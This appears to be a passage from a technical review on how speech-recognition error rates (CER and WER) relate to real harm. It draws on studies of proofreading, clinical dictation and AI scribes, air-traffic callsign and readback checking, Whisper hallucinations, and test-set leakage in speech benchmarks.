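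In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) asked two groups of people to proofread typed sentences for swapped letters. The group looking for swaps that produced a non-word ("trcak" for "track") caught 89% of the errors, while the group looking for swaps that produced another word ("trial" for "trail") caught 81%. Both groups knew what kind of error to expect and checked one sentence at a time, which is easier than reviewing a clinic letter at the end of a shift.

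Shi and Zhou (2007), in *Are Some Speech Recognition Errors Easier to Detect than Others?*, gave ten native speakers real recogniser output from eight dictated paragraphs, containing 140 errors. The readers found a little under three quarters of them. They found errors more easily when the wrong word was a different part of speech from the correct one. All ten noticed the error in "summary will have to make my travel arrangement", but eight missed "signal transaction", probably a mistake for "signal transduction", a term from cell biology.

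Shi and Zhou's readers also had more trouble with errors next to other errors than with isolated ones. Harrington and colleagues tested an open-source recogniser on spontaneous speech by young British men. It replaced pronouns more often than any other kind of word, and these substitutions often came in runs of consecutive errors. A wrong pronoun in such a run may therefore be harder to notice than one on its own.

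None of these studies gave readers both a greedy and a language-model transcript of the same recording, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that readers overlook more errors in the language-model transcript. The figures from Schotter and colleagues may even understate the difference, because their wrong words were accidents of spelling that didn't fit the sentence, while a language model favours words that do.

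A language model usually leaves fewer errors for readers to overlook, but those that remain may be harder to notice. In Schotter and colleagues' study, readers missed 11% of the non-words and 19% of the wrong real words. In the worst case for the language model, every error from greedy decoding is a non-word and every error left after language-model decoding is a real word. The model would then have to remove about 42% of the errors before readers missed fewer of them, since they would miss about 11 errors in either 100 non-words or 58 wrong real words. The bigram model in the early Wall Street Journal experiment exceeded this threshold by removing 61%, while the n-gram model in Bataev and colleagues' recent experiment fell short by removing a third. If readers missed half of the real-word errors instead of 19%, the threshold would rise to 78%.

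Actual thresholds should be lower, since some greedy errors are real words. Shi and Zhou also found that errors were easier to spot in sentences with fewer errors, which favours the language model. Careful review can catch most errors of either kind. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, the error rate of dictated notes fell from 7.4% to 0.4% after professional transcriptionists corrected them. But the share of errors involving clinical information rose from 15.8% to 26.9%, so these were harder to catch than the rest.

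Software can decode the same acoustic-model table twice, once greedily and once with a language model, then show the language-model version and highlight the words where the greedy version differs. In the Pekahiah example, a greedy transcript close to the sound would have alerted the reader to the name.

The number of highlights depends on how accurate the recogniser is. The number of edits between two transcripts is at least the difference between their error counts and at most their sum. The modern recogniser that Bataev and colleagues tested on the Wall Street Journal recordings had WERs of 7.71% and 5.14%, so its transcripts differ by between about 3 and 13 edits per 100 words, which a reader could check. For the 2014 system of Hannun and colleagues, the minimum is 22 edits per 100 words, and most readers would soon stop checking them.

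Highlighting the differences between transcripts decoded with and without a language model can't catch an error that appears in both. If the speaker says "five" but the acoustic model scores "nine" above "five", neither transcript contains "five" and there is no difference to highlight. How many dangerous errors this method would catch in practice is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to test.

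### Steering the decoder towards expected terms

Speech-recognition software can sometimes use a list of the rare words likely to come up. In air-traffic control, a radar display lists the aircraft in the area, and a controller is nearly always talking to one of them. Nigmatulina, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication*, used this list to recognise callsigns more accurately.

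Their software first spells out each callsign in the ways a controller might say it. DLH5KX, for instance, can be "lufthansa five kilo x-ray" or "hansa five kilo x-ray". It then makes these word sequences more probable in the language model for that one utterance, and again when it rescores the candidates. The table shows the results without radar data and with both steps:

| Test recordings | Callsigns on the list (median) | WER | Callsigns fully correct |
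| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy public radio | 29 | 28.0% → 23.4% | 41.3% → 69.7% |
| Noisy public radio, some calls without a callsign | 28 | 30.7% → 27.2% | 50.5% → 71.3% |
| Prague controllers | 5 | 3.1% → 3.1% | 94.2% → 97.4% |
| Vienna controllers | 19 | 9.2% → 8.2% | 84.6% → 96.3% |

In Prague, the share of callsigns with an error fell from 5.8% to 2.6% while the WER didn't change, so WER alone would not have shown the improvement. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system that also reached a callsign accuracy above 96% with surveillance data.

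On the noisy recordings, about three callsigns in ten were still wrong. Nigmatulina and colleagues note that a longer list makes it easier for the system to pick the wrong entry. Using the list may also make wrong callsigns harder to detect. Without it, the recogniser wrote "ryanair four bye bye" for "ryanair four tango mike". Software that compares the transcript with the radar can reject that callsign because no such aircraft exists. A decoder that favours callsigns on the list is more likely to substitute the callsign of another aircraft nearby, which would pass this check. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, which a control centre would need to know before relying on the method.

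In medicine, the equivalent is a list of drugs and diagnoses. Grigoryan and colleagues call their method phrase boosting. During beam search, the software gives a candidate text a bonus for each piece that continues a listed phrase, so a long drug name receives bonuses before it is complete. They tested this on English medical recordings with a list of about 1,000 terms, and measured how well the terms were recognised with an F-score like Zhou's, which falls when the recogniser misses a term or writes one that nobody said.

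| Beam search | WER | F-score for listed terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additions | 15.09% | 55.5% |
| Phrase boosting | 14.47% | 70.2% |
| 6-gram language model | 14.00% | 66.1% |
| Both | 13.55% | 74.2% |

The language model alone had a lower word error rate (WER) than phrase boosting alone, but phrase boosting was more accurate on medical terms. A hospital that chose between them by WER would therefore get less accurate transcriptions of those terms. Using both gave the best results on both measures.

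The gain is likely to be smaller in a real clinic. Grigoryan and colleagues took their terms from the dataset itself and left out those that the recogniser already handled well, so the list suited the recordings unusually closely. The outcome also depends on the software. With another decoder and 100 terms from financial calls, boosting raised the F-score from 73.2% to 76.7% but also raised the overall WER from 15.02% to 15.16%. The F-score also combines missed terms with false ones, although a drug that nobody mentioned is a worse error in a medical record than a garbled name.

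### Recognisers that correct or invent speech

Recognisers with a built-in language model can also correct the speaker's mistakes. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper, on recorded slips of the tongue. When the speaker got a sound wrong, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81% of the time and the slip itself 2% of the time. When the speaker said the wrong word, it wrote the intended word 43% of the time and the spoken word 31% of the time.

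Correcting a speaker's slips is welcome in subtitles. In air traffic control, a system that checks pilots' readbacks is meant to catch their mistakes, and a recogniser that corrects those mistakes could hide them. The effect extends beyond slips. In a manual check of everyday speech around children, *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) found that Whisper had changed words in 42% of utterances in ways that made them more grammatical or complete than the human transcript.

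A language model might correct a speaker's own mistakes, which is a reason to decode greedily when the transcript needs to preserve them. *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024) leaves the n-gram model out of its CTC recognisers for this reason, as teachers want to see learners' errors.

In the worst case, a recogniser writes fluent text unrelated to the speech, which researchers call hallucination. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), this can happen because Whisper's decoder can give fluent text a high probability even when there is little or no evidence of speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 86.88% for Whisper large-v3 on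 recordings without speech. They reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the network's internal signals, which slightly lowered accuracy on real speech.

Greedy CTC decoding seems far less prone to producing fluent but off-topic text when someone is speaking. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a CTC recogniser and a transducer on 10,058 recordings, most of them with noise, echo or other damage. They flagged transcripts that were very different from the reference, nearly always because the two shared no four-word sequence, and had an LLM judge which of these were fluent and off-topic. The LLM judged that only 1 of the 185 flagged CTC transcripts was both, against 8 of 116 from the transducer. In one of the eight, "a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" became "other things about her that look like a diamond sword".

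The two recognisers had different training data, so the decoder may not explain the whole difference. The flag also missed some cases. Sayed and colleagues estimate from a sample of unflagged transcripts that the transducer produced about 28 more cases, which would bring its rate to roughly one recording in 280.

A user has no reference transcript to compare with, and fluent text shows few signs of error. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting Whisper's hallucinations in real speech. Text-based methods performed worse without a reference. The best single method used the decoder's internal state instead of the text, so a hospital can use it only with access to the model itself.

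## Whether error rates track harm: human ratings, clinical tests and air traffic control

A hospital that buys the recogniser with the lowest CER may not get the fewest harmful errors. Researchers have tested the link between error rates and harm by asking ordinary readers to rate transcripts, asking clinicians to judge which errors matter, and measuring how transcript mistakes affect medical notes or radio instructions. Readers' ratings follow CER fairly well, and better than they follow WER. Clinicians' judgements follow both only weakly, and in one experiment the number of unsafe notes doubled while WER rose by less than a point.

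### What readers prefer

Thennal and colleagues base their case for CER partly on a rating experiment in English, Arabic and Malayalam. For each language, they ran 50 clips from Common Voice through four recognisers. Twenty people per language listened to the clips, saw the correct text, and rated the transcripts from 1 (gibberish) to 5 (completely accurate). Raters had to give different scores to transcripts that differed, so every clip produced a ranking.

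The researchers then ranked the same four transcripts by CER and by WER. The table gives the average rank correlation between each of these rankings and the raters' order. The last column shows how closely the raters agreed with each other, with 1 as the maximum.

| Language | CER | WER | Agreement among raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Malayalam | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
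| Arabic | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

CER's lead is small but consistent, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Arabic raters included advanced learners as well as fluent speakers, which may be why they agreed less.

However, much of the English agreement came from formatting. The survey asked people to consider punctuation, and CER without normalisation also counts punctuation. When Thennal and colleagues normalised the English texts, the correlation fell to 0.51 for CER and 0.36 for WER. These lower figures are more relevant to most published English error rates, which are normalised.

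Formatting could outweigh a wrong word in the ratings, as a completed question in the paper's appendix shows. The sentence describes a man putting his sword in its scabbard. A transcript with "gabbard" for "scabbard", but with a capital letter and a full stop, scored 4.21, while one with every word right and no capitals or punctuation scored 4.06. Anyone transcribing drug names would want the transcript with the correct words to score higher. The instructions didn't specify a use for the transcripts, and Thennal and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for tasks with other priorities.

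A French study, *HATS* (Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023), also supports CER. In it, 143 volunteers saw a correct sentence and two faulty transcripts of it, and chose the better transcript. The transcripts came from ten recognisers, and at least seven people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. In the 371 pairs on which all the raters agreed, the transcript they preferred had the lower CER 77% of the time and the lower WER 63% of the time.

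Ties explain part of that gap. CER gave both transcripts the same score in 17% of these pairs and WER in 23%, and the researchers counted every tie as a failure. For example, when the French "encore du rock" ("still rock") became "encore du rok" in one transcript and "corps du rock" ("body of rock") in the other, WER was the same for both, but CER was 7% for the misspelling and 29% for the nonsense phrase. Without ties, CER agreed with the raters in about 93% of the remaining pairs and WER in about 82%, so CER has an advantage beyond its finer scale.

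The percentages don't apply to ordinary output, because Bañeras Roux and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many with equal scores or with metrics that disagreed. They note that earlier work had found WER closer to human perception than CER. They suggest that their results may differ because their raters had a written reference, whereas people who hear the audio don't compare spellings, or because French has many silent letters. Thennal's English raters had both the audio and the text and still agreed more with CER, which is evidence that the effect isn't limited to French.

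Measures that compare meaning did better than either error rate. The best one in the French study, which compares embeddings of whole sentences instead of single words, agreed with the raters in 90% of the unanimous pairs. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten LLMs on the same pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the raters in 94% of the unanimous pairs and 79% of all pairs, while the smallest model agreed in 50% of the unanimous pairs, the rate expected by chance.

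All these raters had the correct text beside the transcript. A nurse reading a patient's record doesn't have that text, and could easily miss an error like "lasix" for "lithium". The rating studies therefore measure how bad an error looks once the rater knows about it, but not how likely it is to mislead a reader.

### What clinicians consider harmful

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) studied harm directly, using 298 patient utterances with transcription errors from 42 conversations. Half of the conversations were real telephone calls after cataract surgery, made by an automated agent from Ufonia, the company where several of the researchers work. The others were mock GP consultations. Commercial recognisers from Google and Deepgram produced the transcripts.

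Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct text, with a few earlier turns of the conversation for context. They judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and labelled it 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact, or 2 for a change with significant impact.

They chose the same label 79% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, especially since most errors had no impact. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

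κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. The clinicians therefore achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. They disagreed mostly about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one, and they settled their disagreements in discussion to produce a single set of labels.

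Ellis and colleagues then compared these labels with 28 automatic measures. They describe the association for CER, WER and similar measures as moderate and less stable than the association for measures of meaning. Kendall's tau measures how consistently the more harmful transcripts also scored worse, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 the maximum. It was 0.23 for CER, whose results are in an appendix, and 0.21 for WER. The best measure, a small network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reached 0.42.

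In another comparison, CER had the smallest gap of the 28 measures between seriously harmful and harmless transcripts. Average CER was only 6.2 points higher for the seriously harmful ones, while average WER was 14.8 points higher. But CER is normally much lower than WER, so its gaps tend to be smaller too. Tau is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale, and by that measure CER is slightly ahead of WER, though neither is close to good enough for finding the dangerous transcripts.

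One transcript with a harmless error scored worse on all 28 measures than another with an error that clinicians labelled as significant. The significant error came from a mock consultation in which the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient confirmed the lips but said "Not throat", which the recogniser wrote as "not so". The transcript therefore no longer ruled out a closing throat, which can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The CER was 8.75%. In the other consultation, a patient who was asked about nausea said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians saw no change in meaning, but the CER was 25%.

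The correlations of 0.75 for the readers' ratings and 0.23 for the clinicians' are not directly comparable. Besides using different formulas, the studies differed in what people judged. Thennal's raters compared four transcripts of the same sentence, so the subject matter was constant, while the clinicians judged errors in different sentences, where one might concern an allergy and another a goodbye. Ellis and colleagues also left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some with a high WER, which brought the average WER to about 50%. This removed the easy cases, in which an error rate of zero correctly predicts no harm. The correlation would probably be higher over all of a hospital's transcripts.

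Both results can therefore be right. CER is a reasonable way to compare recognisers on the same recordings, but it is poor at identifying which transcripts a clinician should check first. Nguyen and Zang found a similar pattern in text recognition.

### Using an LLM as a clinical judge

Clinicians can't label every test transcript, so Ellis and colleagues used an LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to imitate them. The model receives the correct conversation and the recogniser's version and assigns a label from 0 to 2. To produce the final instructions, the researchers used a program that tried a set of instructions on labelled examples, gave the model feedback on its mistakes, and had it write improved versions. Rating a serious error as harmless carried the largest penalty.

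They used 218 of the 298 utterances for this process, 30 to choose among the versions, and the remaining 50 for the final test. The judge matched the agreed labels in 45 of the 50 (90%), with a κ of 0.816. The clinicians' initial labels had matched them in 94% and 80% of cases.

That is a good result for a difficult task, but it rests on only 50 cases, and the 95% interval for κ runs from 0.65 to 0.93. Two eye specialists jointly decided the labels, even for the GP consultations, so the judge may have learned to match their particular views. Performance also depends heavily on the model. With the same instructions, Gemini had an average κ of 0.79 over five runs and GPT-5 had 0.46, so a hospital that switched models would need to test the judge again.

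The test contained no perfect transcripts, so it didn't measure how often the judge would wrongly flag a correct one. The judge also needs the correct text for comparison, so it is useful for testing recognisers before a hospital buys one but can't check live transcripts, for which no correct text exists.

Some of its rules are also debatable. Under the final instructions, changing "once a day" to "twice a day" counts as a minor error, but it could double the dose of a strong painkiller or a blood thinner. Clinicians should read such a judge's instructions before using it, which they can at least do here because the instructions are in plain English.

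### From a noisy recording to an unsafe note

When an AI scribe's LLM writes a note from a transcript, it might correct a transcription error from context or turn a garbled phrase into a confident false statement. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 52 hours of recordings from 272 consultations in which actors played the patients.

The researchers added noise to the recordings and kept everything else the same. Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version with greedy decoding, and Qwen3, an LLM from Alibaba, wrote a structured note from each transcript. Differences between notes for the same consultation therefore come from the noise.

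GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored each note from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a set of clinical facts that physicians had checked. A note that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning it had at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient.

The table shows results for steady background noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic. The speech has about 32 times the power of the noise at 15 decibels (dB) and about three times at 5 dB.

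| Recording | WER | Unsafe notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 16.54% | 13.60% |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 17.25% | 27.21% |
| Steady noise, 10 dB | 18.02% | 25.74% |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 20.63% | 40.44% |

The quietest noise raised WER by 0.71 points and increased the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74. Even if none of the original 37 stayed unsafe, a rise that large would be very unlikely by chance. The slight improvement at 10 dB is a difference of four notes and is probably due to chance.

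The 0.71-percentage-point rise in WER, which Jiang and colleagues call negligible, adds about 12 errors to a consultation of average length. The average recording lasts about 11.5 minutes, or roughly 1,700 words at 150 words a minute. The extra errors could include a lost "not" or a changed dose.

Still, by the same estimate the clean transcripts already had about 280 word errors each, so 12 more can hardly explain twice as many unsafe notes unless they were much more harmful than the rest. Many of the original errors probably came from missing fillers such as "um", which Whisper often leaves out. WER also shows only the net change, so if noise removes ten harmless errors and adds 22 others, some of them in descriptions of symptoms, the total rises by 12.

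To find out which errors matter, the researchers calculated a negation error rate, the share of consultations in which at least one clinically relevant item has the wrong status, for example when "no fever" becomes "fever". The rate was 19.12% without added noise and 34.93% with other people's voices in the background at 15 dB. Jiang and colleagues report that steady noise also raised it substantially. In one example, a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript omits "don't". In a consultation of 1,700 words, omitting that word adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the CER.

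A consultation counts once in the negation error rate whether it has one negation error or ten. The rate therefore measures how many patients are affected, and it will tend to be higher for long consultations than for short ones.

The safety-critical error rate applies to the finished note instead of the transcript. It is the share of consultations in which the note from the noisy recording contained a false safety flag, such as a warning symptom the patient never mentioned, that the note from the clean recording did not. With steady noise, it was 44.12% at 15 dB and 66.18% at 5 dB. These figures look worse than the unsafe rate partly because the measure counts every new false flag without subtracting old ones that disappear, and is zero for the clean recordings by definition. It also leaves out warnings that the note should have contained but didn't.

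Background voices did much more damage than steady noise. At 15 dB, 66.91% of the notes were unsafe. Whisper can transcribe other people's words or invent some, and the LLM then cannot distinguish them from what the patient said. In one example, a transcript about a sore ankle gained the sentence "I take Metformin", which would put a diabetes drug in the patient's record.

The researchers also tried having the LLM support each safety-related entry with an exact quotation from the transcript, and a simple program deleted entries if their quotations weren't in it. In the loudest steady noise, this cut the unsafe rate from 40.44% to 33.46%. The remedy stops the LLM from making things up, but it compares the note only with the transcript, so the false entry still passes if the transcript wrongly contains "I take Metformin".

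The main weakness of the experiment is the grading. Physicians checked the facts, but GPT-5.2 assigned the scores, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often physicians would have agreed with them. Jiang's examples of dangerous errors include "two hours" becoming "two days", because it could make an urgent problem seem less urgent, but the instructions for Ellis's clinical judge count a change from "two days" to "two weeks" as a minor error. Two LLM judges could therefore give very different unsafe rates for the same notes.

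The experiment also had no clinician to review the notes. Because it used only one recogniser and one decoding method, it can't show whether a separate language model would have made the notes safer, or whether the doubling would occur with another recogniser.

### Air traffic control

Radio messages are easier to check for dangerous errors than consultations are, because most of their critical content is in a few fixed items: the call sign, the instruction, and a value such as an altitude or a heading. Small differences in spelling can change these items completely. *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Motlicek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "climb to two thousand" and "climb two two thousand". The added "w" is one error in 21 characters, a CER of 4.8%, and it changes the altitude from 2,000 feet to 22,000.

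The aircraft manufacturer Airbus ran a competition that scored systems on both transcribing speech and detecting call signs. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of 22 teams on five hours of real radio traffic in accented English. The organisers scored call-sign detection with F1, which falls when a system misses a call sign or reports a false one.

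| Team | WER | Call-sign F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocapia-LIMSI | 7.62% | 82.41% |
| UWr | 8.42% | 79.39% |
| UWB-JHU | 8.76% | 77.04% |
| CRIM | 9.41% | 80.17% |
| Team 5 | 9.55% | 77.62% |

The winner was best at both tasks, but CRIM ranked fourth of these five by WER and second by call-sign detection. With a WER below 8%, the winner still missed about one call sign in six. Some of these misses were not transcription errors. Each team used separate software to find call signs in its transcripts, and pilots and controllers often shorten call signs, so some of the differences in F1 come from that software.

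The 2018 scores are of little use for judging later systems because Airbus never released the test recordings. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues declined to compare their results with the competition's for that reason. On an hour of other Airbus recordings, their best WER was 14.4%. Chung's 2026 WER of 16.70% was measured on radio traffic with Czech accents, so it doesn't show that the technology has got worse since 2018.

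Chung's system is an LLM that takes audio as input. To check read-backs, it labels the call sign, instruction and value in each message, and software then compares the two speakers' labels. In one recording, the controller cleared an aircraft to descend to flight level 110 (about 11,000 feet), and the pilot read back 130. The system transcribed both messages correctly, and the comparison revealed the mistake.

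That is what a safety monitor should do, but Chung demonstrates it on only two exchanges, one with an error and one without. The larger test, on 56 messages, covers only the labelling. The system had an F1 of 95.5% for call signs, 66.7% for instructions and 67.4% for values, and it labelled 21 of the messages entirely correctly. Chung attributes much of the shortfall to inconsistent human labels, for example when the reference includes the "at" in "at one four knots" and the system leaves it out. This is plausible, but inconsistent labels also make it impossible to tell from this test how often the system gets an altitude wrong.

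False alarms are likely to be a serious problem for any such monitor, because most pilots read back correctly. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 exchanges contain a read-back error, and that the recogniser gets the value wrong in 5% of messages from either speaker. About 97 of the 990 correct exchanges would have at least one wrong value in the transcript. The monitor would raise about 107 alarms, nine in ten of them false, and controllers would soon learn to ignore them. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever recognition errors are much more common than read-back errors.

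Published detection rates vary considerably. Chung cites an earlier comparison in which people judged read-backs with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system judged them with 59.9%, and another study with a detection rate above 80%. A detection rate is of limited use without the number of false alarms, since a monitor that raised an alarm at every message would detect every error.

### Scores that reflect consequences

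Another approach keeps a single score but gives dangerous errors more weight. Chang and colleagues studied ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport and used the opinions of five tower controllers from Beijing to weight each kind of information. A call sign counts 1.00, a runway 0.95, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. Their risk score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for safer results.

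An LLM, GPT-4o mini, first extracted the instructions from correct transcripts of 1,000 messages, with a risk score of 0.45. With transcripts from Whisper's large model, the score fell to 0.07, and the share of messages it got entirely right fell from 16% to zero. Transcription errors therefore prevented the LLM from extracting most of what it could extract from correct text. But this was a general-purpose recogniser with no training on radio traffic, and the LLM was weak even with perfect text. The result is a reason for caution about combining the two, but it can't be used to estimate how a specialised system would perform.

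A weighted average can still hide a dangerous error if enough other items are right. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, avoid this with a score that in effect multiplies the items instead of adding them:

score = exp[ (w₁ · log(m₁ + 0.00001) + w₂ · log(m₂ + 0.00001) + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …) ]

Here m is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one, and w is its weight. The small number is there because zero has no logarithm. For an instruction to change altitude, the weights are 1 for the call sign, 1 for the altitude and 0.5 for a condition such as "after passing RIVER". The two methods then give these scores:

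| Item missed | Weighted average | Multiplied score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Condition | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Altitude | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Readers would recognise a score of 0.01 as unacceptable, but they might take 0.60 for a mediocre result. Controllers rated 200 outputs for acceptability, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the multiplied score, 0.59 with a weighted average and 0.44 with an ordinary F1 score. The experiment used only text input, so it doesn't show how well the score would work for comparing speech recognisers.

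The weights may not transfer from one setting to another. Conditions had a weight of 0.95 in the Beijing controllers' ratings for ground traffic, where an instruction to stop short of a runway is a condition. In the larger study, which had 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India and covered a wider range of traffic, the weight was 0.50. An airport that adopts such a score should base the weights on ratings from its own controllers.

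### Choosing a measure for each use

Of the studies testing these medical and aviation systems, only the one by Ellis and colleagues reports CER. The others report WER or scores for particular items, so applying their findings to CER requires inference. That inference is fairly strong, because neither CER nor WER accounts for the meaning of an error. But nobody has measured whether CER rises more clearly than WER in Jiang's noisy recordings.

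CER is still worth calculating, since it costs almost nothing once a reference transcript exists. For safety-critical work, a buyer should ask for at least one further measure that fits the task:

| Use | Measure to add to CER |
| --- | --- |
| Dictated notes | Share of drug names, doses and negations transcribed correctly |
| AI scribes | False and missing facts in the finished note, with clinicians' labels for severity |
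| Identifying aircraft | Share of call signs fully correct, with a separate count of those that match another aircraft |
| Checking read-backs | Read-back errors missed, and false alarms per hour |

Measures of this kind also take less work than they appear to. Checking how often a recogniser gets doses wrong means listening only to the doses, which is much quicker than transcribing whole consultations.

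Tests of dictated doses need large samples because the worst errors are rare. If a recogniser makes no mistakes in n doses, the true error rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Fifty correct doses therefore rule out only error rates above about 6%. A hospital would need about 3,000 doses without an error to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. It would need even more if a few doctors dictated most of them, since a recogniser that transcribes one doctor's speech well will tend to get all of that doctor's doses right.

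## How the choice of test recordings changes the reported rate

A test's result applies only to recordings like the ones in it, even if the test includes thousands of dictated doses. The same recogniser, with the same decoding, can have a CER of about 2% on one set of recordings and 7% on another. A recogniser can also score well because its training data contained the test sentences.

### Clean, noisy and conversational speech

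LibriSpeech has two test sets of English audiobook readings, one clean and one noisier and harder. Likhomanenko and colleagues ran the same acoustic model on both and decoded its output with a word 4-gram model. The CER was 1.8% on the clean set and 7.2% on the harder one, and the WER was 5.0% and 14.4%. On the harder set, their best neural language model lowered the CER only to 5.7%, so the choice of recordings affected the CER far more than the choice of language model did.

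Wrong words also tend to be closer to the correct spelling on clean audio. CER divided by WER is 0.36 on the clean set and 0.50 on the harder one, so wrong words on the harder set had almost 40% more wrong characters on average.

Conversation is usually harder to transcribe than reading, because people hesitate, break off and interrupt each other. It is difficult to say how much harder from results in different languages, as Nahabwe and colleagues show without intending to. They trained the recogniser XLS-R on 50 hours of speech in each of these languages and decoded without a language model:

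| Language | Speech | CER | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afrikaans | Read | 1% | 2.79% |
| Akan | Conversational | 9.4% | 29.8% |
| Bemba | Conversational | 13% | 44.07% |
| Luganda | Read | 10.54% | 49.67% |

Read Luganda had a higher WER than conversational Bemba, so the language or the collection must matter as well as the speaking style. Without the last row, conversation would seem at least ten times as hard as reading. The collection probably matters, because the Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu recordings all came from a single corpus, and w2v-BERT had a WER below 8% in all three after 50 hours. Language family doesn't explain these low rates, since Xhosa and Zulu are related to Luganda and Bemba, while Afrikaans descends from Dutch.

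A better comparison keeps the country and the recogniser the same and changes only the recordings. Zolkepli tested current systems on a public benchmark of Malaysian speech, with 820 clips in 12 categories that range from telephone calls to singing. These are five of the results, without further training:

| Recogniser | CER, mean of 12 categories | CER, telephone calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 8.4% | 17.3% |
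| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.9% | 17.8% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 41.6% | 15.1% |

The first four systems have nearly the same CER on the whole benchmark, but on telephone calls Qwen3-ASR has less than half the CER of the other three. The overall figure would therefore give a call centre little help in choosing among them. There were only 66 telephone clips, so small differences between systems mean little, but a gap of ten points is probably real.

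Parakeet had a much lower error rate on the calls than on the other clips. It doesn't support Malay, and English is common in the calls: 45 of the 66 call clips contained at least two English words, compared with about one in six of the other clips. How hard a recording is therefore depends partly on the recogniser, so a hospital can't assume that the categories one system did badly on will also be difficult for another.

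Whether a system appears to be improving can depend on the test recordings. Zolkepli trained Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, on recordings from a Malaysian call-centre dataset. Between the second and tenth passes through the data, the model's CER fell from 39.7% to 30.9% on other calls from that dataset but rose from 28.4% to 36.6% on the public benchmark.

Many tests also leave out speech that mixes languages. The typical model that Zolkepli trained on five languages had a CER of 15.0% on ordinary sentences in those languages and 36.2% on sentences with English words and phrases mixed in. The mixed sentences used synthetic voices, which may account for some of the gap. But clinicians in many countries mix English terms into their speech, as the Korean dialogues showed, and a test in one language would not reveal the problem.

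### Leakage

A test is meant to measure how well a recogniser transcribes speech it has never encountered. Leakage occurs when some of the test material is also in the training data, which makes the error rate too low. How much it matters depends on what leaked and on the decoding:

| Material in the training data | Greedy decoding | Language-model decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test recording and its transcript | CER too low | CER too low |
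| Another person's reading of the same sentence | CER may be somewhat too low | CER may be somewhat too low |
| The sentence, in the language model's text | No effect | CER too low |

When the test recordings use new voices but repeat sentences from the training recordings, the acoustic model can already have learned the word sequences. This is likely to affect the reported rate most in recognisers with a strong built-in language model.

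Leakage is easy to miss because people who assemble large speech collections often copy recordings from smaller ones and give them new names. Zolkepli found 151 recordings from FLEURS, a widely used set of read sentences in 102 languages, among the 1,250 clips of the 50-language test. They included every test clip in Estonian, Latvian, Occitan and Slovenian. The evidence was that each clip's length matched that of a FLEURS recording of the same sentence to within 0.02 seconds. Eighteen of the 151 came from the training portion of FLEURS, so a recogniser trained on FLEURS, such as Omnilingual ASR, may already have learned from them.

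Zolkepli had removed all test sentences from the study's own training data, but the copying also compromised the obvious independent check on the results, FLEURS, which covers 11 of the 50 languages. In seven of these, the main collection had taken clips from FLEURS. In Tajik, 181 of 200 FLEURS test clips contained a sentence that someone also read in the training data.

Only Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona allowed a fair check on recordings with different texts, speakers and microphones. In these languages, the typical model kept 79% of the improvement that training had produced on the original test. So most of the improvement came from learning the languages, and about a fifth from learning what the original collection sounded like. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the models can transcribe other read sentences, but it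 doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to a clinic, because FLEURS contains no conversation.

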